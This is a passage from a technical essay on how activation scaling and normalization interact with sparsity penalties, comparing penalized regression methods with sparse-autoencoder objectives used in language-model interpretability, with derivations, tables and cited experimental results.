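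Another option is to estimate the scaling from the data, as *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) does for ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. The paper notes that there is no consensus on standardizing, which makes a common penalty more appropriate but can remove signal and cause instability in variables that hardly vary. In ridge regression, standardizing is equivalent to using a penalty proportional to each variable's variance. The paper's method instead estimated a penalty multiplier for each of eight groups of DNA methylation measurements, using 20 normal and 17 precancerous tissue samples. The multipliers rose with variance from 0.03 to 0.3 over six groups, then jumped to more than 700 million for the last two, which all but removes those groups. The estimated penalties therefore increased with variance, as they do under standardization, but not by the same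 amount, although 37 samples are too few to rely on the exact numbers.

### Variables that are nearly always one

Binary variables are a hard case because the standard deviation of a 0/1 variable depends on how common the ones are. The usual advice is to standardize them like any other variable; *Sparse Regression with Multi-type Regularized Feature Modeling* (2018) takes this advice from a 1997 paper by Tibshirani. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) worked out how standardizing them affects the estimates.

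They study the elastic net, which has both a lasso penalty $\lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j|$ and a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$. Let $\tilde{x}_j$ be column $j$ after centring and division by $s_j$. If these columns are at right angles, the estimate in the original units is

$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{S_{\lambda_1}(\tilde{x}_j^\top y)}{s_j\,(\tilde{x}_j^\top \tilde{x}_j + \lambda_2)}$$

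A binary variable with a share $q$ of ones has variance $v = q(1-q)$. Without noise, and for a positive effect $\beta$ large enough to survive the threshold, the formula reduces to

$$\hat\beta = \frac{n v \beta - \lambda_1 s}{n v + \lambda_2 s^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. For the lasso, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and the estimate is $\beta - \lambda_1 s/(nv)$. The shrinkage depends on $q$ unless $s$ is proportional to $v$, so the columns need dividing by their variance. For ridge regression, $\lambda_1 = 0$ and the dependence on $q$ disappears when $s^2$ is proportional to $v$, which calls for the standard deviation. The elastic net would need both at once, and no single $s$ satisfies both conditions. Larsson and Wallin get round this by leaving the columns alone and multiplying both penalties on each variable by $v$, which gives $(n\beta - \lambda_1)/(n + \lambda_2)$, whatever $q$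 is.

They write the scaling as $s = v^\delta$, so δ = 0 means no scaling, δ = 1/2 means scaling by the standard deviation, and δ = 1 means scaling by the variance. The table applies the noiseless lasso formula to a true effect of 1, with λ set in each row so that the estimate for a balanced variable is 0.80.

| Scaling of the column | 50% ones | 90% ones | 95% ones | 99% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
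| None (δ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation (δ = 1/2) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Variance (δ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The same holds for variables that are nearly always zero, since $v$ is the same for $q$ and $1-q$. All the variables in the table have the same effect on the response, yet standardization, the default in many software packages, drops one because it is unbalanced.

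When there is noise, variance scaling makes irrelevant variables more likely to be selected if they are unbalanced. As $q$ approaches one, the variance of the lasso estimate goes to zero for δ below 1/2 and to infinity for δ of 1/2 or more. The chance of selecting the variable tends to zero for δ below 1/2 and to one for δ above it, even if the variable has no effect. Suppose λ is set so that variance scaling selects an irrelevant balanced variable only 0.3% of the time. By Larsson and Wallin's formula for the selection probability, it then selects an equally irrelevant variable with 99% ones about 55% of the time. Standardization would keep both at 0.3%. The choice is therefore between equalizing the risk of false discoveries, with standardization, and equalizing the shrinkage of real effects, with variance scaling. The √n rule for activations involved much the same choice.

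Columns are rarely orthogonal in practice, so Larsson and Wallin also ran simulations with correlated variables. One simulation had 500 observations and 1,000 variables. Twenty of the variables had a true effect of 1, and their shares of ones ranged from 50% to 99%. Without scaling, the estimate for the variable with 99% ones was consistently zero. Larger values of δ increased the variance of the estimates for unbalanced variables, as the theory predicts, and correlation between the variables did not change the pattern.

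Their comparison on real data is the most direct evidence against the idea that tuning λ can make up for the choice of normalization. They fitted the lasso to four datasets, once with standardized variables and once with max-abs scaling, which divides each variable by its largest absolute value and so leaves 0/1 variables unchanged. They chose λ by cross-validation, that is, by how well the fit predicted held-out observations. In *triazines*, a set of drug-like compounds, max-abs scaling gave a coefficient of zero to all five variables with the largest coefficients under standardization. It dropped two of the top five in *w1a*, one in a housing dataset and none in *a1a*, a census dataset.

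The effect of δ on prediction error also varies by dataset. On an electricity-load dataset, Larsson and Wallin reached low error with any δ they tried, whereas on *triazines* the error depended strongly on δ. They suggest tuning δ like any other setting, and conclude that the choice of normalization is part of the model, not just of data preparation. In data with both binary and continuous variables, for example, max-abs scaling makes the lasso treat a flip of a balanced binary variable as comparable to a change of four standard deviations in a standardized continuous one. An analyst who uses this scaling is choosing that ratio, even without having considered it.

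### Groups, penalty weights and whole tables

The group lasso keeps or drops a group of related columns as a whole, such as the columns that encode the levels of one category, by penalizing the length of the group's coefficient vector. Simon and Tibshirani argued in 2012 that scaling each column is not enough for such groups. As *Predicting Responses from Weighted Networks with Node Covariates* (2022) explains, they replace each group's columns with orthonormal columns that span the same space. The penalty then applies to $\lVert X_G \beta_G \rVert$, the length of group $G$'s contribution to the prediction, so it no longer matters how the analyst coded the category.

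In simulations from *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018), standardization noticeably reduced the group lasso's estimation error when some levels were much more common than others. The benefit vanished as the levels became equally common, which fits Larsson and Wallin's account of imbalance as the source of the problem.

Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, uses scaling to improve variable selection. The adaptive lasso first fits an ordinary regression and then gives each variable a penalty weight of $1/|\hat\beta_j|^\gamma$, for some positive γ, so that variables with large initial coefficients are penalized less. To compute it, Zou divides each column by its weight, runs the plain lasso and divides the resulting coefficients by the weights again. Choosing penalty weights is therefore equivalent to rescaling the columns before running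 the plain lasso.

One of Zou's simulations shows how much the weights can matter. Three variables each have a true coefficient of 5.6 and a fourth has no effect. Zou generated 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes, fitted the lasso at every λ, and checked whether any λ selected exactly the three real variables. With 60, 120 and 300 observations (and less noise each time), the lasso succeeded in 55%, 51% and 53% of the datasets. The adaptive lasso with γ = 1, which amounts to rescaling the columns, succeeded in 67%, 89% and 100%. But in another simulation, with 20 observations and heavy noise, the plain lasso predicted better.

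Multiple factor analysis scales each table of variables by a single constant. *Multiple factor analysis* (Abdi, Williams and Valentin, 2013) describes the method for cases such as several experts rating the same wines, each on their own set of scales. The method divides each expert's table by its first singular value, which measures how far the table extends along its strongest direction. It then joins the tables and finds the main directions of variation they share. The division prevents any expert from dominating the result merely because their ratings have a larger spread along one direction.

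Equalizing the first singular value would be a poor choice for layers with one dominant direction. In Pythia-1.4B, equalizing the total norm left the effective penalty on ordinary features nearly four times as high at layer 12 as at the final layer. Equalizing the first singular value instead would raise that ratio to about eleven, because it matches the layers on the direction least related to ordinary features. The right constant for a block depends on which part of the block one wants to compare.

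### From regression to sparse dictionaries

When an SAE's decoder is fixed, finding the best feature activations for a single token is a lasso problem in which the coefficients cannot be negative.

| Penalized regression | Sparse dictionary, for one token |
|---|---|
| Response, one value per observation | Activation, one value per coordinate |
| Column for one variable | Decoder direction of one feature |
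| Coefficient | Feature activation |
| Scaling a column | Changing a decoder norm |
| Scaling the response | Dataset scaling |
| Reweighting the observations | Scaling coordinates separately, or whitening |

The table shows why the units view is partly right. Dataset scaling multiplies the response by a constant, like quoting house prices in pounds rather than thousands of pounds. This is not a problem for lasso users, who retune λ anyway, and a variant called the square-root lasso doesn't need retuning when the response is rescaled. The problems in the examples above came from scaling columns.

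Holding every decoder direction at norm one corresponds to standardizing the columns in regression, apart from the centring. Anthropic's equivalent penalty, on the length of each feature's contribution, does the same and resembles Simon and Tibshirani's penalty for groups. By Tibshirani's argument, both assume that contributions of a given length are equally probable for every feature, so a feature for Chinese text and a feature for closing brackets get the same prior distribution. If some kinds of feature are much stronger than others, the penalty is too small for the weak ones or too large for the strong ones. Weighting the penalty separately for each feature, as Zou does for each regression coefficient, would be one remedy.

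The word "standardization" can mislead here. An SAE researcher who standardizes the coordinates of the activations performs the same operation as Tibshirani, but those coordinates are the observations in each token's regression, not its variables. Larsson and Wallin's exponents therefore do not apply. The relevant precedent is weighted least squares, which gives less weight to observations with noisier errors. Whitening weights directions instead, in inverse proportion to the variance of the activations along them. This would be the right choice if reconstruction errors mattered less in directions where the activations vary more, which is also an assumption.

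Whitening also shortens decoder columns that lie along high-variance directions. If the researcher then sets every decoder norm to one in the new coordinates, the threshold for a feature becomes proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. A feature along a direction with ten times the standard deviation has to be ten times as large to be worth using.

Sardy's criterion gives some support to equal norms even when there are more columns than rows, as in an SAE. It leaves all the penalties equal for a dictionary made of several orthonormal bases. But a learned dictionary usually has many features crowded into some parts of the space and few in others, and the criterion would penalize the features in crowded parts more heavily.

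### Learned directions and rare features

In regression the columns are given, whereas an SAE learns them. Training an SAE can therefore rescale a decoder direction, which creates the decoder-norm loophole. Lasso has no such loophole because fitting it cannot change a variable's units.

When the columns are learned, the penalty can also influence which directions exist. Zou's simulation contains a small version of this. Its irrelevant fourth variable has a correlation of 0.23 with each of the three real ones, which are negatively correlated with one another, and it points in nearly the same direction as their sum (the cosine is 0.85). A single coefficient of 3.9 on it reproduces 72% of the signal's variance, whereas the three true coefficients add up to 16.8. The L1 penalty therefore favors the fourth variable, but the lasso can select it only because it is already among the variables. An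 SAE can learn such a direction during training if three concepts often occur together, and a stronger effective penalty makes a direction for their sum more favorable.

Rarity is where borrowing from regression would mislead most. A binary variable that is almost always zero has one coefficient for the whole dataset. The lasso charges for that coefficient in full, although it improves the fit on only a few observations, and this is what variance scaling corrects. An SAE pays for a feature separately on each token where the feature is active. Take a feature of size $a$ that appears alone on a share $p$ of the tokens. With the basic SAE loss and the best feature activation, $a - \lambda/2$, including the feature lowers the average loss by

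$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $a$ is above $\lambda/2$. The share $p$ multiplies the benefit and the cost alike, so it has no influence on whether the feature is worth having. Dividing an SAE's decoder directions by some function of how often they are active, in imitation of Larsson and Wallin, would correct a bias that the L1 penalty does not have.

A rare feature can still be left out, because the dictionary has a limited number of places. Suppose one place is left for either a feature of size 1 on 10% of tokens or a feature of size 3 on 1% of tokens. With λ = 0.1, the common feature lowers the average loss by 0.090 and the rare one by 0.087, so including the common one gives the lower loss. With λ = 1, the reductions are 0.025 and 0.063, so including the rare one does. In this simplified setting, a stronger penalty favours rare, strong features over common, weak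 ones. Changing the scale of the activations at fixed λ has the same kind of effect, although no individual feature is penalized for being rare.

In regression, an analyst who is unsure how to scale the variables can also try several ways and keep the one that best predicts held-out responses, as Larsson and Wallin recommend for δ. An SAE has no separate response to predict, only its own input. Each way of weighting the coordinates defines the reconstruction error differently, so the training losses of a whitened and an unwhitened SAE are not comparable. Comparing the two SAEs requires a metric that does not change with the normalization, such as how much their reconstructions worsen the language model's predictions.

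## The view that the objective should not depend on scale

A training objective can be independent of scale, like the metrics researchers use to compare trained SAEs. If the length of an activation is arbitrary, researchers should not have to measure it before choosing λ. Under a scale-free objective, a value of λ would carry over between layers, models and papers, and L0 could not change with depth merely because activation norms grow.

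It is easy to check whether an objective qualifies. Multiply every activation by α and take the counterpart SAE from before, whose feature activations and reconstructions are all α times as large. If the error term $E$ grows as $\alpha^p$ and the penalty $S$ as $\alpha^q$, the loss becomes

$$\alpha^p E + \lambda \alpha^q S = \alpha^p \left[ E + \lambda \alpha^{q-p} S \right]$$

The balance holds only if $p = q$. Squared error has $p = 2$ and the L1 penalty has $q = 1$, which gives the λ/α derived earlier.

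### Dropping the square

The simplest repair is to use the length of the error instead of its square:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Both terms now grow in proportion to α, so λ is a pure number. Suppose an activation consists of one feature of length $a$ and, at right angles to it, a part of length $r$ that the dictionary cannot explain. For λ below 1, the best feature activation is

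$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}\, r$$

or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.6 and $r = 4$, a feature of length 5 comes out as 2 and a feature of length 2 drops out. In data ten times larger, the first feature has length 50 and comes out as 20, and the second still drops out. Under squared error the threshold is a fixed length, λ/2, whereas here it is a fixed share of what remains unexplained.

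Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, made the same change to penalized regression and explained why it helps. A lasso penalty has to outweigh the chance correlations between the noise and the variables, or irrelevant variables enter the model. Those correlations affect the coefficients through the gradient of the squared error, which at the true coefficients is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, σ. The right λ is therefore proportional to σ, which is unknown and hard to estimate when there are more variables than observations. The gradient of the root mean squared error is the gradient of the mean squared error divided by twice the root. At the true coefficients, the numerator and denominator are both proportional to σ, so it cancels.

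For 100 observations and 500 variables, with the 95% confidence level and safety factor of 1.1 that Belloni and colleagues recommend, their formulas give λ ≈ 86σ for the lasso and λ ≈ 43 for the square-root lasso, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the response is a house price, recording it in pounds rather than thousands of pounds multiplies the lasso's λ by a thousand but doesn't change the square-root lasso's. They also prove that the square-root lasso's estimation error shrinks at the same rate as that of a lasso with known σ. They still standardize the variables, because taking the square root removes the dependence on the response's units but not on the scale of the columns. In an SAE, the response corresponds to the activation and the columns to the decoder vectors, so decoder norms still need fixing.

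In an SAE, the root has an advantage over dataset scaling because it takes its scale from the error rather than the norm. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average norm mostly measures a single dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found. Their SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error was in other directions. A penalty tied to the error would therefore scale with the size of the ordinary features.

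The drawback of this view is that it assumes the unexplained part behaves like noise, but some of what an SAE leaves out is features the dictionary has no room for. A layer with many weak features leaves a larger error, which raises the threshold there and makes weak features even less worth representing.

### One root per token or one per batch

Belloni and colleagues take a single square root of the squared error over the whole sample. SAE training can do the same over a batch, or take a square root for each token and average the results. Both versions are scale-free, but they weight tokens differently.

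Taking a separate root for each token gives the same gradient as using squared error with a sparsity coefficient of $2\lambda\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$ for that token and multiplying the token's whole loss by $1/(2\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert)$. If λ = 0.1 and two tokens have errors of length 1 and 10, their coefficients are 0.2 and 2, so in the equivalent squared-error loss the poorly reconstructed token has ten times the penalty per unit of feature activation. That token also has less relative influence on the decoder, because its decoder gradient per unit of feature activation is the same size as the other token's, rather than ten times as large as it would be under ordinary squared error.

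When the square root is taken once over the whole batch, both tokens get the same coefficient, 2λ times the root mean squared error, or about 1.4. Their relative weights are therefore the same as under squared error. But one extreme token changes the penalty for all the others. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, one error vector 310 times as long as the others makes the coefficient about five times as large.

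An ordinary SAE encoder cannot fully optimize the per-token version of the objective. Its threshold for each feature is a learned offset, the same for every token, while the best threshold depends on how much of that token remains unexplained. Goldenstein, Sulam and Romano (2024), in *Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU*, put the root into the encoder instead. Their replacement for ReLU sets each input's threshold at λ times the length of what the thresholding removes. Doubling the input therefore doubles the threshold, and the same features stay active. They proved that one λ can work for every noise level, and found that their encoder made denoising much more stable when the noise at test time differed from the noise in training. Denoising is a more favourable case than interpreting a language model, because the residual in denoising really is noise.

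### Penalizing the count

Replacing the L1 penalty with a count of active features removes shrinkage but makes the objective more sensitive to scale. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which are trained on squared error plus λ times L0. Scaling the data by α leaves the count unchanged ($q = 0$), so the effective coefficient is λ/α². For a lone feature of length $a$, leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the loss and including it adds λ, so the feature is worth including only if $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. At λ = 0.25 this threshold is 0.5, and data ten times larger need λ = 25 to keep the same features. The 8.8-fold growth in norm that Kumar and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B would change the effective penalty about 77-fold, compared with 8.8-fold under L1.

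The gradient that trains the thresholds depends on scale in the same way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that a threshold stops moving when the reconstruction benefit of features right at the threshold equals λ. That benefit is the threshold times the component of the error along the decoder direction. Both factors are proportional to α, so the benefit grows as α².

If the sparsity penalty counts active features, dividing the squared error by the variance of the data makes the objective independent of scale, because neither term then has units. With an L1 penalty, the same division only reverses the dependence on scale. Lieberum and colleagues scale the data to a mean squared norm of one, which has nearly the same effect. With either method, one dominant direction in the data can set the scale.

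Even a perfect correction for scale would not give every model the same λ for the same L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, tuned JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 of roughly 16, 32 and 64. They used λ = 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B, and 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 small. The ratio of Gemma's λ to GPT-2's falls from 5 to 2.8 to 1.25. If the models' activations differed only in scale, the ratio would be the same at every L0. The dictionaries differed somewhat in size and the L0 values matched only approximately, but a fourfold change in the ratio probably also reflects differences in the activations other than scale.

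Another option is to penalize the distance from a target L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest the penalty $\lambda(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, and McDougall and colleagues use a similar one for *Gemma Scope 2*. This makes L0 less sensitive to scale, but not independent of it. When activations are larger, each extra feature reduces the reconstruction error by more, while the penalty for a given L0 stays the same, so L0 settles further above the target.

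Other disturbances can also move L0 away from its target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256 ended up at 122 and 203 when the researchers added strong noise before the threshold, and overshot the target by 30% at another noise level. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept their L0 by construction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, instead adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches the target. This compensates for any factor of α², but leaves other settings in fixed units.

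### A penalty whose shape depends on scale

Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 combines JumpReLU with a smoother penalty:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right), \qquad c = 4$$

Tanh is nearly linear near zero and levels off at one. For contributions much smaller than 1/4, the penalty is close to an L1 penalty with coefficient 4λ. For contributions well above 1/4, each active feature adds about λ to the penalty, whatever the size of its contribution. Anthropic's usual scaling to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$ determines which part of the curve the features fall on.

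In a model with 4,096 coordinates and 50 equal, orthogonal features active on each token, Anthropic's scaling gives a mean norm of 64 and each feature a length of 9.1. Halving a feature's activation then barely changes its penalty, as if the penalty simply counted active features. If the same data is scaled to a mean norm of one and $c = 4$ is kept, each feature has length 0.14, and halving it cuts its penalty by 46%, compared with 50% under L1. At this scale the penalty is close to L1 and shrinks activations again.

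No value of λ can undo this, because λ changes the height of the curve and not its width. Restoring the old optimum takes two changes: multiplying λ by α² and dividing $c$ by α. Three more numbers in the recipe have units:

- The starting threshold has to grow with α. Anthropic gives 0.1 as the starting value of a "log threshold", which read literally means a threshold of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a widely used code library, sets the threshold itself to 0.1 in its version of the recipe.
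- The bandwidth, 2 in Anthropic's recipe, also has to grow with α.
- A small extra penalty on inactive features, which keeps them from dying, is a sum of lengths. Its coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ has to grow with α as well.

Anthropic's recipe sets the initial encoder offsets from a sample of the data so that about 10,000 features are active on each token. This part of the recipe is already scale-free, because it gives the same starting features in any units, provided that the starting threshold is in those units too. Anthropic had not extensively tested the separate choices, so the recipe is evidence that the combination works, but not that each number matters.

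Bandwidths are easy to copy wrongly between recipes. Google uses a bandwidth of 0.001 with a norm of about one, so the bandwidth is 0.1% of the norm. Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 is about 3% of the norm in a model with 4,096 coordinates, although Anthropic's gradient trains all the parameters and Google's trains only the thresholds. Decode Research's example for Google's loss has 1,024 coordinates and a bandwidth of 0.01. If the example's inputs are scaled to a norm of 32, as they would be under Anthropic's rule, the equivalent of Google's setting is 0.032, about three times the example's bandwidth. The guide advises users to try a larger bandwidth if L0 does not fall, which is consistent with the default being too narrow for the units.

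The same guide describes an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time, subtracts it, and stops when the remaining error is shorter than a set length, which is the same for every input. According to the guide, some models and layers may need a length of 10 or even 50. Other proposals, such as *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, change the SAE's architecture to handle varying norms.

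### Fixing the number of features

A TopK rule has no λ, and rescaling a layer by α does not change the rule's ranking of features. To revive dead features, Gao and colleagues add a second squared error to the loss. Both this error and the main one grow as α².

Researchers must still choose $k$, and the best value depends on how they measure quality. Gao and colleagues found that a larger $k$ made features harder to explain by simple token patterns but made the effects of removing a feature more concentrated. As $k$ increased, the best score for predicting known concepts from single features improved and then got worse.

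In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that a given set of activations has a correct L0 and propose a way to find it. They train SAEs at several values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Features that mix several concepts tend to resemble one another, so the average should be lowest at the correct L0. In a synthetic dataset with 11 active features per input, the minimum was at 11. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 they identified was also the one at which SAEs best detected concepts from a few features. Since cosines have no units, the method could set $k$ separately for each layer without reference to scale.

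TopK does not protect against unequal scaling of directions. When a coordinate is enlarged, features that point along it rank higher, and errors along it count for more.

BatchTopK relaxes TopK's rule of $k$ features per token so that harder tokens can have more. It keeps the $Bk$ largest feature activations across a batch of $B$ tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch contains two tokens with the same four features, at sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the first token and exactly double on the second. The four largest values are 8, 6, 4 and 4, so the second token keeps three features and the first keeps one, although their activations point in the same direction. TopK would keep two on each. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant doesn't change which features either method keeps, but rescaling each token by its own norm does under BatchTopK. Scoring features by cosine would remove the advantage of tokens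 with larger norms.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes this in terms of the multipliers that enforce the two constraints. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, and BatchTopK has one for the entire batch. A multiplier acts as a penalty on each active feature, so BatchTopK resembles an L0 penalty whose λ automatically grows by a factor of α² when the activations grow by a factor of α.

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Start-of-text tokens had the fewest, even though their activations are exceptionally long in many models. Length alone therefore does not determine how many features a token gets, and an activation that is nearly the same every time needs very few. At an average of 32 active features, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it also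 had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every $k$, but it degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$.

Once training ends, a BatchTopK SAE again depends on the scale of its input activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that the finished SAE uses a single global threshold so that a token's features do not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold to the smallest positive feature activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. The threshold is a fixed length, so it does not adapt when a user runs the SAE on activations with larger norms.

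The table shows how each loss changes when all activations are multiplied by α. For JumpReLU SAEs, the starting thresholds and bandwidths must also be multiplied by α.

| Objective | Effective coefficient at unchanged settings | What restores the old optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error + L1 | λ/α | Multiply λ by α |
| Squared error ÷ variance + L1 | αλ | Divide λ by α |
| Unsquared error + L1 | λ | Nothing needed |
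| Squared error + L0 | λ/α² | Multiply λ by α² |
| Squared error ÷ variance + L0 | λ | Nothing needed |
| Squared error + tanh | λ/α for very small activations, λ/α² for large ones | Multiply λ by α² and divide $c$ by α |
| Squared error + target-L0 penalty | λ/α² | Multiply λ by α² |
| TopK or BatchTopK | No coefficient | Nothing needed |

### Does every layer need the same number of features?

Using one $k$ for all layers assumes that every layer has the same number of concepts. McDougall and colleagues do this in *Gemma Scope 2*, with target L0 values of 10 and 100 at every layer. Any difference between layers in the number of concepts must then appear in the reconstruction error.

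Bussmann and colleagues rejected the assumption that every token needs the same number of active features, because some tokens contain more information than others. The same could be true of layers. Suppose one layer has 40 features active on a typical token and another has 80. With $k = 60$ at both, the first layer's SAE has 20 extra places to fill, and the second layer's SAE has to leave out or merge 20 real features.

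A common penalty would let the two layers have different values of L0. But the penalty is comparable across layers only if the error is measured in a common unit. That unit could be the total norm, the norm outside a dominant direction, or the error left by the SAE, and these can rank the layers differently. Unsquared error uses the error left by the SAE. A researcher who picks it no longer has to measure the activations, but has still decided that a feature is worth including when it is large compared with what the dictionary misses.

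## Whether a changed sparsity balance changes the features or only their number

A wrong $k$, or a λ too strong for a layer's activation norms, may change only how many features the layer's SAE finds, or it may also change their directions. On the units view, the weakest features drop out, the others keep their directions, and a better λ brings the missing ones back. If the remaining directions also move, a feature that looks like "Chinese text" may partly represent something that often accompanies Chinese text, and normalization affects what the features mean as well as how many there are.

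### Two features that often occur together

An example with two features shows how this happens. Their directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are orthogonal and have unit norm. The activation is $d_1$, $d_2$, or $d_1 + d_2$, each on 20% of tokens, and zero on the rest. Each feature is therefore present on 40% of tokens. They occur together on 20%, compared with 16% if they were independent, so they are weakly correlated, at 0.17. The dictionary can hold two unit-norm directions, and the loss is the squared error plus λ for each active feature.

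The true directions reconstruct every token perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ on tokens that contain both features. If the first direction instead tilts towards the second by an angle θ, one feature can cover both the tokens with $d_1$ alone and the tokens with the sum. The squared error is then $\sin^2\theta$ on tokens with $d_1$ alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on tokens with the sum. The total error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2$, where θ is 31.7° and the error is 0.382. The tilt reduces the penalty by λ, so it lowers the loss once λ exceeds 0.382.

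| λ | Best first direction | Best second direction | Tokens with $d_1$ alone | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.382 | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Exact | 0.8 |
| 0.382 to 0.618 | $0.85\,d_1 + 0.53\,d_2$ | $d_2$ | Imperfect | 0.6 |
| 0.618 to 1 | $0.71\,d_1 + 0.71\,d_2$ | $d_2$ | No active feature | 0.4 |

A lone feature of length one is worth including as long as λ is below 1, so neither true feature is too weak for the penalty anywhere in the table. Yet $d_1$ disappears from the best dictionary at λ = 0.382. Someone who tracked only L0 would see it fall and might conclude that the SAE had only become slightly sparser. Rescaling the activations can cause the same change. At λ = 0.3, shrinking all activations by a fifth raises the effective penalty to 0.47, which moves the best dictionary from the first row to the second.

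### L0 below and above the true number

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this kind of mixing in trained SAEs. Their smallest synthetic dataset has five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then initialized an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Each of the other four directions gained a component of the first feature, but not of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative, and when it was zero, no such component appeared. Below an L0 of 1.7, the learned directions barely resembled the true features.

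This mixing can lower the squared error. Suppose feature $i$ is active, and feature $j$ is present but excluded by the limit on active features. Tilting direction $i$ towards $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ recovers some of the missing feature and reduces the error by about $2 m_i m_j \varepsilon$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the sizes of the two features. On other inputs, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when some inputs contain more than $k$ features.

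The proof assumes an SAE without offsets and predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes coincide, even negatively correlated ones. The trained SAEs did not show this pattern, probably because they have a decoder offset. The offset already supplies the average of what is missing, so tilting direction $i$ toward or away from $j$ helps only if $j$ is missing more or less often than usual when $i$ is active.

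In a larger dataset with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training an SAE at an L0 of 5 corrupted every direction, while training at an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who compare SAEs by plotting fidelity against L0 would therefore rank the wrong dictionary above the right one.

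The damage from a low L0 can also persist after L0 rises. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end. An effective penalty that is too strong is therefore riskier than one that is too weak. With plain squared error and a single λ for the whole model, the layers with the smallest norms would be most at risk of too strong a penalty.

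One result gives the units view more support. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's recipe on the same data, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. The two-feature example has a similar plateau, since every λ below 0.382 gives the same dictionary. A moderate error in scale does no harm on such a plateau. But the synthetic activations in their experiment consist entirely of a few dozen clear features. Real activations probably contain features of all sizes, so the plateau may be narrow or absent.

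### The evidence from language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so tests on real activations need indirect measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used the average cosine between decoder directions as an indicator of mixing. They also measured the performance of sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a known concept from a few features. In both models, the average cosine jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked just above that point. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

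The figure of 200 is less certain than the trend. At layer 5 of Gemma, the average cosine is nearly flat over a long range above the jump, so it rules out a very low L0 but doesn't identify the best one. At layer 12, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK but closer to 250–300 for JumpReLU. Probing has limits too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found one version of sparse probing to be the most reliable metric tested, but even that version was poor at separating variants of the same SAE design, such as SAEs that differ only in L0.

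A layer may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma's layer 12, the activations' projections onto most decoder directions were smaller than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group of projections was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some features in the same SAE were active too often and others too rarely. A global change of scale or λ can't correct both problems.

A dictionary can still mix features when the sparsity balance is right. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that squared error also mixes correlated features when the dictionary has too few entries for them. In its example with negatively correlated features, a larger L1 penalty did not help, but a dictionary with enough entries recovered the true features.

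### How much changes with the random seed alone

The two features in the second row of the two-feature table are interchangeable, so the random initialization would determine which direction tilts. Real SAEs also depend on initialization, on a much larger scale, so a difference between two normalizations means little without knowing how much runs with the same normalization but different initializations differ.

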